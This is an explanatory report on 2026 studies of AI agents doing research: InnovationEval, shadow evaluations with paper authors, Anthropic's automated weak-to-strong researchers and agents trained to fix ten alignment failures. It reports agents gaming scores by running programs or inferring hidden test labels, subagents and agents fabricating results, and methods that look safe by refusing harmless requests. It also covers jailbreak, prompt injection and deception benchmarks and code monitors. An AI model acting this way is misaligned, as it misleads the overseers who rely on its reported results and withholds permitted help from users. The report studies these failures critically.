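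Runs in the small contests take so little compute that agents can repeat them many times. In May, Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 runs with 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 GPU-hours per run. A run in the SDPO paper's science tests took about 24 GPU-hours, so InnovationEval's whole budget would have covered only about 125 runs of that size. An agent testing twenty ideas could have tried each about six times, including the runs needed to find good settings and fix mistakes. OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes equations was on a very different scale, with about 10,000 agents.

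### What one target can show

InnovationEval is strong evidence that these two models couldn't reliably produce a method as good as SDPO with this budget. The misleading write-ups are also a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on such agents, regardless of which method Epoch chose as the target.

InnovationEval is weaker evidence about how AI compares with human researchers. Epoch chose a published method that worked, and researchers tend not to publish the many that don't. If only one in ten good research teams would find an improvement as large as SDPO's with the same resources, most such teams would fail the test too. A fairer comparison would give the same task and budget to several teams who hadn't read the paper.

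A single target also can't show which model is better at invention. Sol beat Fable 5 in InnovationEval, but Fable 5 did far better than Sol in Prime Intellect's contest. The two tests may require different skills, or one model may have been lucky. Even after 24 hours in the speedrun, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, or about 8% of the gap between the baseline and the human record.

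Epoch plans to expand the test and repeat it, but it can't use SDPO to measure invention in models that already know the method. Each new generation of models needs a target from a more recent paper. If scores rise, it will be hard to tell whether the models have become more inventive or the new target was easier to find, unless Epoch uses enough different methods to average out differences in difficulty.

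## Open research questions: agents against the authors of unpublished papers

The speedruns and InnovationEval could score an agent's result by running it, but most research questions can't be scored that way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions with a method they call shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet, have an agent work on it, and ask the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

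Other projects have submitted AI-written papers to conferences where reviewers don't know who wrote each paper. Kirgis and colleagues consider this a weak test because conference reviewing is erratic. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also generate papers cheaply and announce only the successes. If reviewers mistakenly accept one worthless paper in ten, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

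### Two questions and six days

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first, which Kirgis and colleagues call the Personas paper, came from a team that included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute. A persona is a model's stable pattern of behaviour, and it can influence how readily the model reward hacks, for example. The team asked whether researchers can split a persona into traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters.

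If you train a model on cheerful text and subtract its old parameters from its new ones, the difference is a direction that represents cheerfulness. If you find another direction for formality and add both to the original model, the model should become cheerful and formal, provided the two traits don't interfere with each other. The agent had to find a method for shifting traits this way, show whether the shifts combine, and test whether they affect some behaviour the training hadn't targeted. The main alternative is activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the parameters alone.

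The second paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as patient records. Its accuracy can drop without anybody noticing when new patients differ from earlier ones. The agent had to design an alarm that relies on something specific to this kind of model and goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data changes harmlessly.

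Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits, and internet access. It could delegate work to subagents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions, and could check its remaining time and money at any point. The agents originally had five days, but Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth because both had submitted drafts that their own reviews rated "Weak Reject". People otherwise intervened only to fix a bug in OpenClaw and to ask for more readable papers.

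### The Personas run

The agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. A quick test of the first method gave some basic positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Agents in pilot runs had also settled too early, so Kirgis and colleagues had instructed the agent not to write the paper for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough.

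The agent had hoped to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour. An early test found no such effect, and the agent made this negative finding its main result. It quickly repeated the test with larger models and a different model family. When the first blind review gave the draft 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer wanted. A later comparison with a rival steering method, given the same training budget, overturned the paper's main claim. In the extra day, the agent tried a new method, which failed after nine hours on three GPUs. It recorded this failure too and finished with almost two thirds of its money for model use unspent.

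Africa gave the paper 2 out of 6, a clear rejection. The agent had studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) that Africa thought it had picked by hand, and its results didn't hold up when it tried ten. It measured each trait mostly by counting words from a list typical of that trait. But a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the count is weak evidence that anything else has changed. Africa suggested starting from an established set of traits, such as the five that personality psychologists use.

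One finding did interest Africa. Researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, which they call emergent misalignment. The agent found that a model could pick up the style of such answers without the broader misbehaviour. This would be useful to know if true. But Africa noted that emergent misalignment is hard to produce, and suspected that the agent's training sets were too small, so the misbehaviour might have appeared with better ones.

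### Where the agents failed

The table shows the original authors' scores.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Within fourteen hours, the TabPFN agent had ruled out all six approaches it considered, with more than a hundred hours left. It then argued that nothing inside the model gives such an alarm an advantage over methods that work for any model. Nguyen agreed that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but called it "highly non-scientific" to conclude from a few failures that the task is impossible in general.

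Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of both runs and identified five failure modes:

- The agents had poor judgment about what a publishable paper requires. They treated small, hand-made or synthetic datasets as enough to settle a question.
- They didn't solve problems creatively. When an experiment turned out to be too weak, they didn't redesign it or find another way to frame the question.
- They didn't backtrack far enough. They reran and adjusted experiments but never started the project again, although they could have given a subagent a fresh start.
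- They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of the money for model use unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But when a hypothesis did badly in a quick test, the agents usually concluded that the idea was wrong rather than that the test was too weak. Since they began with their most ambitious hypotheses, each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting.

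The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, collected outside reviews by email, wrote code that reproduces every result in their papers, and repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome. So they could carry out long chains of dependent steps, at least when failures produced error messages.

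Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking either. When the evidence went against a claim that would have made their paper more attractive, the agents dropped it. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught every case.

Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators predicted how the agents would do. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the original authors would give a paper at least a weak accept, with answers ranging from 10% or less to 95%. Seven of the twelve expected creativity and judgment to be the main reason for a failure, which fits what happened. They were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. Of the eleven who answered a question about what the logs would show, nine expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, and seven expected it to cherry-pick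 its results.

### Criticising research and improving it

Each agent had a reviewer, a subagent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. They also found many of the faults that the human experts found later. The reviewer in the Personas run objected to the hand-picked traits and asked how anyone could use a fixed list of words to distinguish verbosity from a change of topic. The reviewer in the TabPFN run pointed out that six failed signals don't show that every signal would fail.

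In response to these reviews, the agents ran additional experiments and withdrew claims they couldn't support. But when a reviewer attacked the basis of the work, they mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could describe the paper as honest. A researcher who accepted the criticism of the traits could have taken an established set, written more training text and repeated the main experiments, and the Personas agent had the money to try this. It added caveats instead, which probably contributed to the paper's lowest score, the one for clarity, since Africa complained that heavy hedging obscured what the agent had done.

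Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had trouble setting priorities, because their reviewers listed the fatal faults among many small ones and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents also relied too much on a lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

That recommendation was worth very little. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same tool on 200 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, another leading AI conference. The researchers judged the tool's reviews favourable for 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so a paper with a favourable review from the tool would have only about a 41% chance of acceptance.

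The shadow evaluation's coauthors disagree about what caused the agents' mistakes. Some see a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into their first interpretation of the evidence. If they were locked in, giving the reviews to a new agent that hasn't seen the earlier work might help. If the agents can't tell what a better project would look like, a new one would probably make the same mistakes.

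Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a reward for training models to do better research. But they can't tell whether theirs is reliable, because both papers it reviewed were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Their reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. A proper test would include some good papers, and some bad ones that look good.

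### Objections and a second model

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. If the collaborators' median forecast of a 30% chance of success on each paper had been exactly right, there would still have been a 49% chance that both failed. The detailed reviews and logs are therefore better evidence than the two rejections. Both questions also required original research worthy of a top conference, and agents might do better at extending someone else's work.

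The graders may have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Africa remarked in a side comment that the agent had missed the point of the original paper. But the reviewer subagents, which had no papers of their own on these questions, raised many of the same objections, and bias can't explain the missed page limit.

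As with InnovationEval, no human team worked under the same limits for comparison. The original authors took months and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they set the budgets with the authors' advice, asked only one question from each paper, and saw the agents leave much of the money unspent. Their reply is fair about the money, but less so about the time. The agents also had to submit a paper regardless of what they found, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results.

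The scaffold is a more serious concern. The OpenClaw bug restarted the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the Personas run. Each time, the agent lost some of what it had been working with, which may have made the agents more likely to forget instructions. An expert quoted in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report, thought that the system lacked guardrails and that a stricter system would solve part of the problem.

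To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It did improve on Opus 4.8 by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted, where Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

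The main failures also occurred in the repeat, without the OpenClaw bug, so the bug probably didn't cause them. Another scaffold might still prevent them. Kirgis and colleagues had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold after the pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run, which is much the same mistake the research agents made.

Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the team's leaders, had argued for some time that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon. In Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they acknowledge that this view could have influenced how they ran the study. They recruited collaborators who don't all share it, and next time they want the core team to include people who disagree with them.

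They also published the reviews, the survey answers and the logs of the Personas run, so sceptics can check their interpretation of the run. They withheld the TabPFN logs because that paper wasn't public yet. Even this partial release is unusual. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% came with code but only 38% with the random seeds or records of actions needed to reproduce a run.

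### Newer models and other tests

When the study came out in August 2026, the team hadn't tested Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team was seeking special access. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have appeared since.

The models in the study are already far behind newer models on tasks that can be scored. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own research. In August, Opus 4.8 completed 10.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 22.4%. The later leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Opus 5.5 at 63.3%. It would be surprising if none of this progress carried over to open questions, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much did.

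Other tests of open-ended research cover more papers in less detail. In May, Zhang and colleagues introduced ResearchArena, in which Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, choosing the specific questions themselves. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference, but this was hard to tell from the text alone. The Stanford tool gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between the averages for human papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points.

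The inspection revealed experiments that were too small, planned experiments the agents never ran, and fabrication. Results or settings in the paper didn't match the agent's own files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. The papers cost about $9 each, so this was a much lighter test than a shadow evaluation. But more powerful GPUs didn't improve Codex's scores, which suggests computing power wasn't the main problem here either.

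A test from October found even more fabrication. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories contributed unpublished ideas for following up their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

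The agents in the shadow evaluation were much more honest, perhaps because they were instructed to double-check what subagents reported. If so, fabrication may be easier to reduce than bad judgment. A program can often check a number in a paper against a log file, but it can't easily determine whether five hand-picked traits are an adequate basis for a theory of personas.

FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences presented on 19 November, tests some of the newer models. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, it gives an agent 12 hours and access to powerful GPUs for each of 25 machine learning problems. A hidden test scores the final result, but the agent has to invent its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. Fable 5.2 did best of five models, with an average of 0.523 on a normalised scale, ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five reached what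 Synthetic Sciences considers high performance on any problem. Giving the same agents the same problems with the score visible would show how much they lose by having to judge their own progress.

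## Weak-to-strong supervision: Claude against two human researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents worked on an open problem in alignment research and could check their score as often as they liked. The problem is how to train a model using only the judgments of a weaker one. People may face it if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code was safe to run, so training the assistant on their judgments might teach it their mistakes.

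Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used pairs of AI models to study the problem. A small model, the teacher, stands in for human supervisors, and a larger one, the student, stands in for the system they supervise. The teacher labels a set of examples, and the student trains on those labels, including the wrong ones.

The student can still end up better than its teacher, because it may already be able to do the task and only need to learn which task its trainers want. Suppose the teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets a quarter of them wrong at random. "Positive or negative" will still fit the labels better than any other simple rule, so a student that can already tell positive reviews from negative ones may apply that rule even where the teacher was wrong. But if the teacher labels every sarcastic review as positive, the student may learn to make the same mistake.

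The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR). It compares the student's accuracy with the teacher's and with a ceiling, which is the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on correct labels:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, a PGR of 0.23, and a student at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. If the teacher had scored 78%, one lucky point would raise the PGR by 0.5, so the measure works best when the gap between teacher and ceiling is large.

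Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when they used a GPT-2-level model to teach GPT-4. Adding a training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. But they usually recovered only about 10% when the task was predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Of the three tasks they studied, this one is the closest to real alignment training, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

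### Nine copies of Claude

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, took up the preference task with two small open models from the Qwen family. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- training on all the teacher's labels
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about
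- using the student's own untrained judgments
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days (800 agent-hours in total) and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Anthropic calls the agents automated alignment researchers. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated workspace for writing code and training models. The sandboxes contained no correct labels. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The agents shared findings on a forum and uploaded code for one another to reuse.

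The agents chose their own steps. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing had made them do worse because it pushed them into full experiments before they had checked the assumption behind an idea. But each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets.

A second team of nine agents had no such directions. It soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team still scored a PGR of just under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. The vague hints seem to have helped a lot, although some of the difference could be luck because each condition had only one team.

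In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, agents often dropped a good hypothesis after one weak test. The same mistake would have done less harm here, because a training run took under two hours and the server scored every attempt. Wen and colleagues also found the agents good at diagnosing failures. An agent could see in its logs that training had become unstable, change the settings and try again, whereas a search guided only by scores might have dropped the idea.

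### What the best methods did

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that reached 0.97. All five estimate which of the teacher's labels are reliable, and most use the student to do so.

The method that scored 0.93 relies on consistency. A model that rates answer A above answer B should still do so when B comes first. The method searches the student's internal activity, without labels, for a direction along which the value flips when the two answers swap places. Ideally this direction separates better answers from worse ones, but the search doesn't determine which end corresponds to better answers. The method therefore chooses the orientation that agrees with the teacher on most examples, then trains the student mainly on examples where the direction and the teacher agree.

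Next, the method tries small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and consistent. If *p* is the probability the student gives to A being better when A comes first, and *q* is the probability it gives to A when A comes second, the score for that example is

(1 − |*p* − *q*|) × |2*p* − 1|

A student that gives A a probability of 0.9 in both positions scores 0.8. A student that favours whichever answer comes first might have *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, which scores 0.16. The method repeats the process with 16 random seeds and combines the predictions.

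Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and combines this with the student's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chose B and is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. The probability that A is better is then

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

The student trains on this probability instead of the teacher's label. The method then updates its estimates using the trained student's predictions and trains the student again.

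Many of the ideas had already been published. The search for a direction that flips comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), and Burns and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that consistency could help identify what the student should learn. The method that scored 0.62 treats labels as less reliable when the student's errors on those examples barely shrink during training. Its name, "epiplexity", comes from *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, which introduced the term in January 2026 for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

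Wen and colleagues call some of the ideas "alien", citing a method named overlap density, which scored 0.75. It mainly keeps examples whose labels match those of other examples that the student represents similarly. But Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, had already used the name for a related idea. They wanted to find examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard one, which only the student can learn. The agents' way of scoring examples is different and may be new.

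The methods therefore look like new combinations of known ideas, as the agents' records in the speedruns did. Here recombination was enough to close almost the whole gap. Scores kept rising late in the experiment while the methods became hardly any more complex, so the agents weren't just piling up tricks. They also succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible for this problem, because the server showed right away which experiments had worked.

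### Other data and a production model

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the methods also worked for judging mathematics solutions and computer programs. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. This method depended heavily on the student's untrained judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

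In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure, one of the agents' methods improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement says this was the agents' most effective method, but the technical account by Wen and colleagues says it was the one based on Bayes' rule, which had scored 0.78. If the technical account is right, the method that scored 0.97 wasn't tested on the production infrastructure.

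The method based on Bayes' rule needs the student to have its own preference between the answers. On Anthropic's production data, the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues had only asked it for an immediate choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have elicited more of its knowledge. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results "vanished in production". That is true of this method, but it was the only one tried, and only once, so the failure is weak evidence about the others.

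### Gaming the score

Agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the research problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best, or used the server's feedback to work out some of the correct test labels.

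Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used such hacks. The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten in hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues used the preference task for the main experiment because it was harder to game, and kept mathematics and code for testing the finished methods.

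Even without deliberate gaming, the best of many scores on the same test questions tends to be too high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times, but held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

Luck probably explains only a small part of the agents' lead. If the gap between teacher and ceiling was 20 points, raising the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 meant gaining 14.8 points of accuracy, which is a lot to get from lucky runs. The best method's 0.94 on mathematics is also reassuring, because the agents had developed that method on chat data. A fully hidden test is better evidence. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a follow-up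 on ten other alignment problems, included one.

### How fair was the human baseline?

The two researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent their own. The agents also started with code for the researchers' baselines and could build on each other's findings. So the experiment doesn't show that Claude is four times as good as people at inventing methods.

The agents' 800 hours and the two researchers' seven days were closer in cost than in time. If each researcher worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours between them. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid developers in its 2025 trial, the agents' $18,000 would buy 120 hours of human work, before any computing costs.

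The baseline doesn't look unusually weak. Burns and colleagues typically got about 0.1 on their preference task. They reached 0.3 to 0.4 only by giving the student extra training on chat data and using correct labels, which wouldn't be available in real use, to decide when to stop training. Their models and data were different, so the comparison is rough. Specialists who were free to invent methods would probably have beaten 0.23, but they seem unlikely to have reached 0.97 in a week.

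### What the score leaves out

Anthropic deliberately chose a problem that it calls "unusually well-suited to automation". Jan Leike, a co-author of the experiment, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that PGR makes progress measurable in several areas of alignment research, so automated researchers can work on them.

Calculating PGR requires correct labels, which people supervising a system more capable than themselves might not have. The agents' methods don't use correct labels, but the agents selected those methods with the help of a server that used them. In practice, people would have to choose a method using tasks they can check, then trust it on tasks they can't. The failures on code and on Sonnet 4 show how risky that could be.

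Burns and colleagues point out two other ways such experiments may be too easy. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more readily than today's students copy the errors of a small model. The training text of today's students also includes examples of people doing similar tasks, and abilities that no person has demonstrated may be harder to draw out.

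Methods that rely on consistency have a further problem, because a model can be consistent about things other than truth or quality. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested the search for a flipping direction and several related techniques. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most techniques sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The techniques often did worse when one kind of example was rare, and many were as confident about questions of political values as about school mathematics. No technique handled all these problems reliably.

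Canavan and colleagues warn that standard preference datasets can make such methods look better than they are. Failures may go unnoticed, because people would use the methods where they can't check the answers. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods, and a teacher's labels might steer the student towards the right feature. But if the teacher and the student both favour longer answers, the method that scored 0.93 could reinforce that preference, because it stays the same when the answers swap places and the teacher's labels support it.

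Anthropic hopes that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision could help train agents for work that is harder to score, such as planning research projects. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that at this stage of automation people still have to judge whether results will generalise and whether agents have gamed the metric. An agent that ran the programs to find the right answers could get an excellent PGR, and people couldn't tell from the PGR alone that it had learned nothing from the teacher.

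## Ten measurable alignment failures: automated researchers and 28 specialists

Training away a model's known faults is a more ordinary job for alignment researchers than weak-to-strong supervision. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave this job to Claude agents. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They kept one benchmark for each fault completely hidden from the agents.

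### From a literature survey to a trained model

For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve. Four "librarian" agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey, with instructions for reproducing each method. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They shared a leaderboard, a forum and their code. Each attempt began in a fresh session, so an agent relied on a file of notes to remember what it had tried.

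Before training anything, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" that explained its method and cited at least five related works. The system froze this text, so the agent couldn't invent a better rationale once it had seen the result. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, then read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data, or that trained the small model on answers from Claude or another stronger model. Without the rule against training on those answers, an agent could have taught the small model to imitate Claude. Another monitor checked that the code did what the mini-paper described.

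The agent then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model. It submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returned scores but not the test questions.

### Why one neglected benchmark ruins the score

The evaluator first calculated how much of the available improvement, or headroom, a method had closed on each benchmark:

*c* = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half its headroom. This resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score instead of what a stronger model can reach. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their results:

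*G* = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a method closes 0.5 of the headroom on two benchmarks and 0.05 on a third. The ordinary average is 0.35, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.0125, or about 0.23. Raising the third result from 0.05 to 0.10 would lift the score to 0.29, while raising one of the others from 0.50 to 0.55 would lift it only to 0.24. If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the score is zero.

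Agents therefore had to improve every benchmark, which mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues had a team work on a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the headroom. The same method closed only 2% on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no progress, on average, on the tests they hadn't seen.

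People chose the benchmarks after reading roughly 25 questions and 25 model responses for each candidate. In April, Anthropic had predicted that the bottleneck in alignment research would move from having ideas to designing evaluations. The single-benchmark runs support this prediction, because the same agents produced a general fix or a useless one depending on what people told them to measure.

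### How well the fixes worked

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the version of the study on Anthropic's site, gives the best result for each failure. The last column shows how long the agents took to beat the best idea from a human specialist. For three of the failures, no specialist submitted an idea.

| Failure | What the model did wrong | Headroom closed | Hours to beat best human idea |
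| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | Said things it knew to be false when under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in its data | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% | 6.7 |
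| Privacy violation | Revealed personal information | 57% | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | Took harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Made claims its source didn't support | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it didn't know | 39% | no human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

On the hidden benchmarks, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Some benchmarks were more demanding than others. The one for prompt injection put the model in a new role, as an agent using tools, while the one for power seeking only used different games from the same collection. Beating an untrained model is also a fairly low standard, but doing so for all ten failures is unlikely to be due to luck.

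The methods also worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The largest had 14 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence of whether the methods would work on frontier models.

Petri was the most independent test, because nobody used its results to choose between methods. In Petri, one model invents a scenario and talks to the target for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is the safest. The agents' methods improved the rating for almost every failure and conversation length.

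The improvement varied a lot. In three-turn conversations about prompt injection, the winning method lowered the average rating from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the winning method lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, 28% of the way to the best possible rating, although it had closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just as well in Petri. The later benchmark gains, from the middle of the leaderboard to the top, may therefore not have made the model any more honest. The winner may also have been near the limit of what a small model can learn in half an hour. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, which isn't enough to tell.

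### What the fixes cost

Because a model can become safer by becoming less useful, the evaluator tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, such as keeping to a word limit. It disqualified a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of the three scores fell entirely below the untrained model's. With about 200 questions per test, this rule could miss a loss of more than ten points.

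Instruction-following scores fell with the winning method on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if training had no effect and the tests were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,024 times. The ten runs shared five starting models, so the real probability is higher than that. Still, the training probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

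The published versions of the study describe this differently. Anthropic's summary says Claude's fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The conclusion of the blog version by Chen and colleagues also describes the methods as "preserving" general capabilities, while the paper says "largely preserving", which fits the data better. The blog says automated researchers "can reliably mitigate alignment failures", but the paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

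The versions also differ on what determines whether a fix works. According to the blog, it is "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The paper's wording, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", is more accurate, because another language model grades the answers on many of the benchmarks. This matters because Chen and colleagues argue that the task is comparatively safe to automate. Bowkis and colleagues had warned that automated research could contain systematic errors that human reviewers miss. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues cite this warning to support two opposing points, that benchmarked failures are a safer place to start and that success there may not carry over to the rest of alignment research.

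Refusing harmless requests is another easy way to look safe. In two week-long runs, twelve agents at a time, each with eight GPUs, trained much larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, to do better on ten kinds of harm at once. The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. On the smaller model, the agents found a method that scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner, but the system rejected it because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests. Such refusals were at least part of the reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run, and the winner only just passed the check for them.

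### The specialists' ideas

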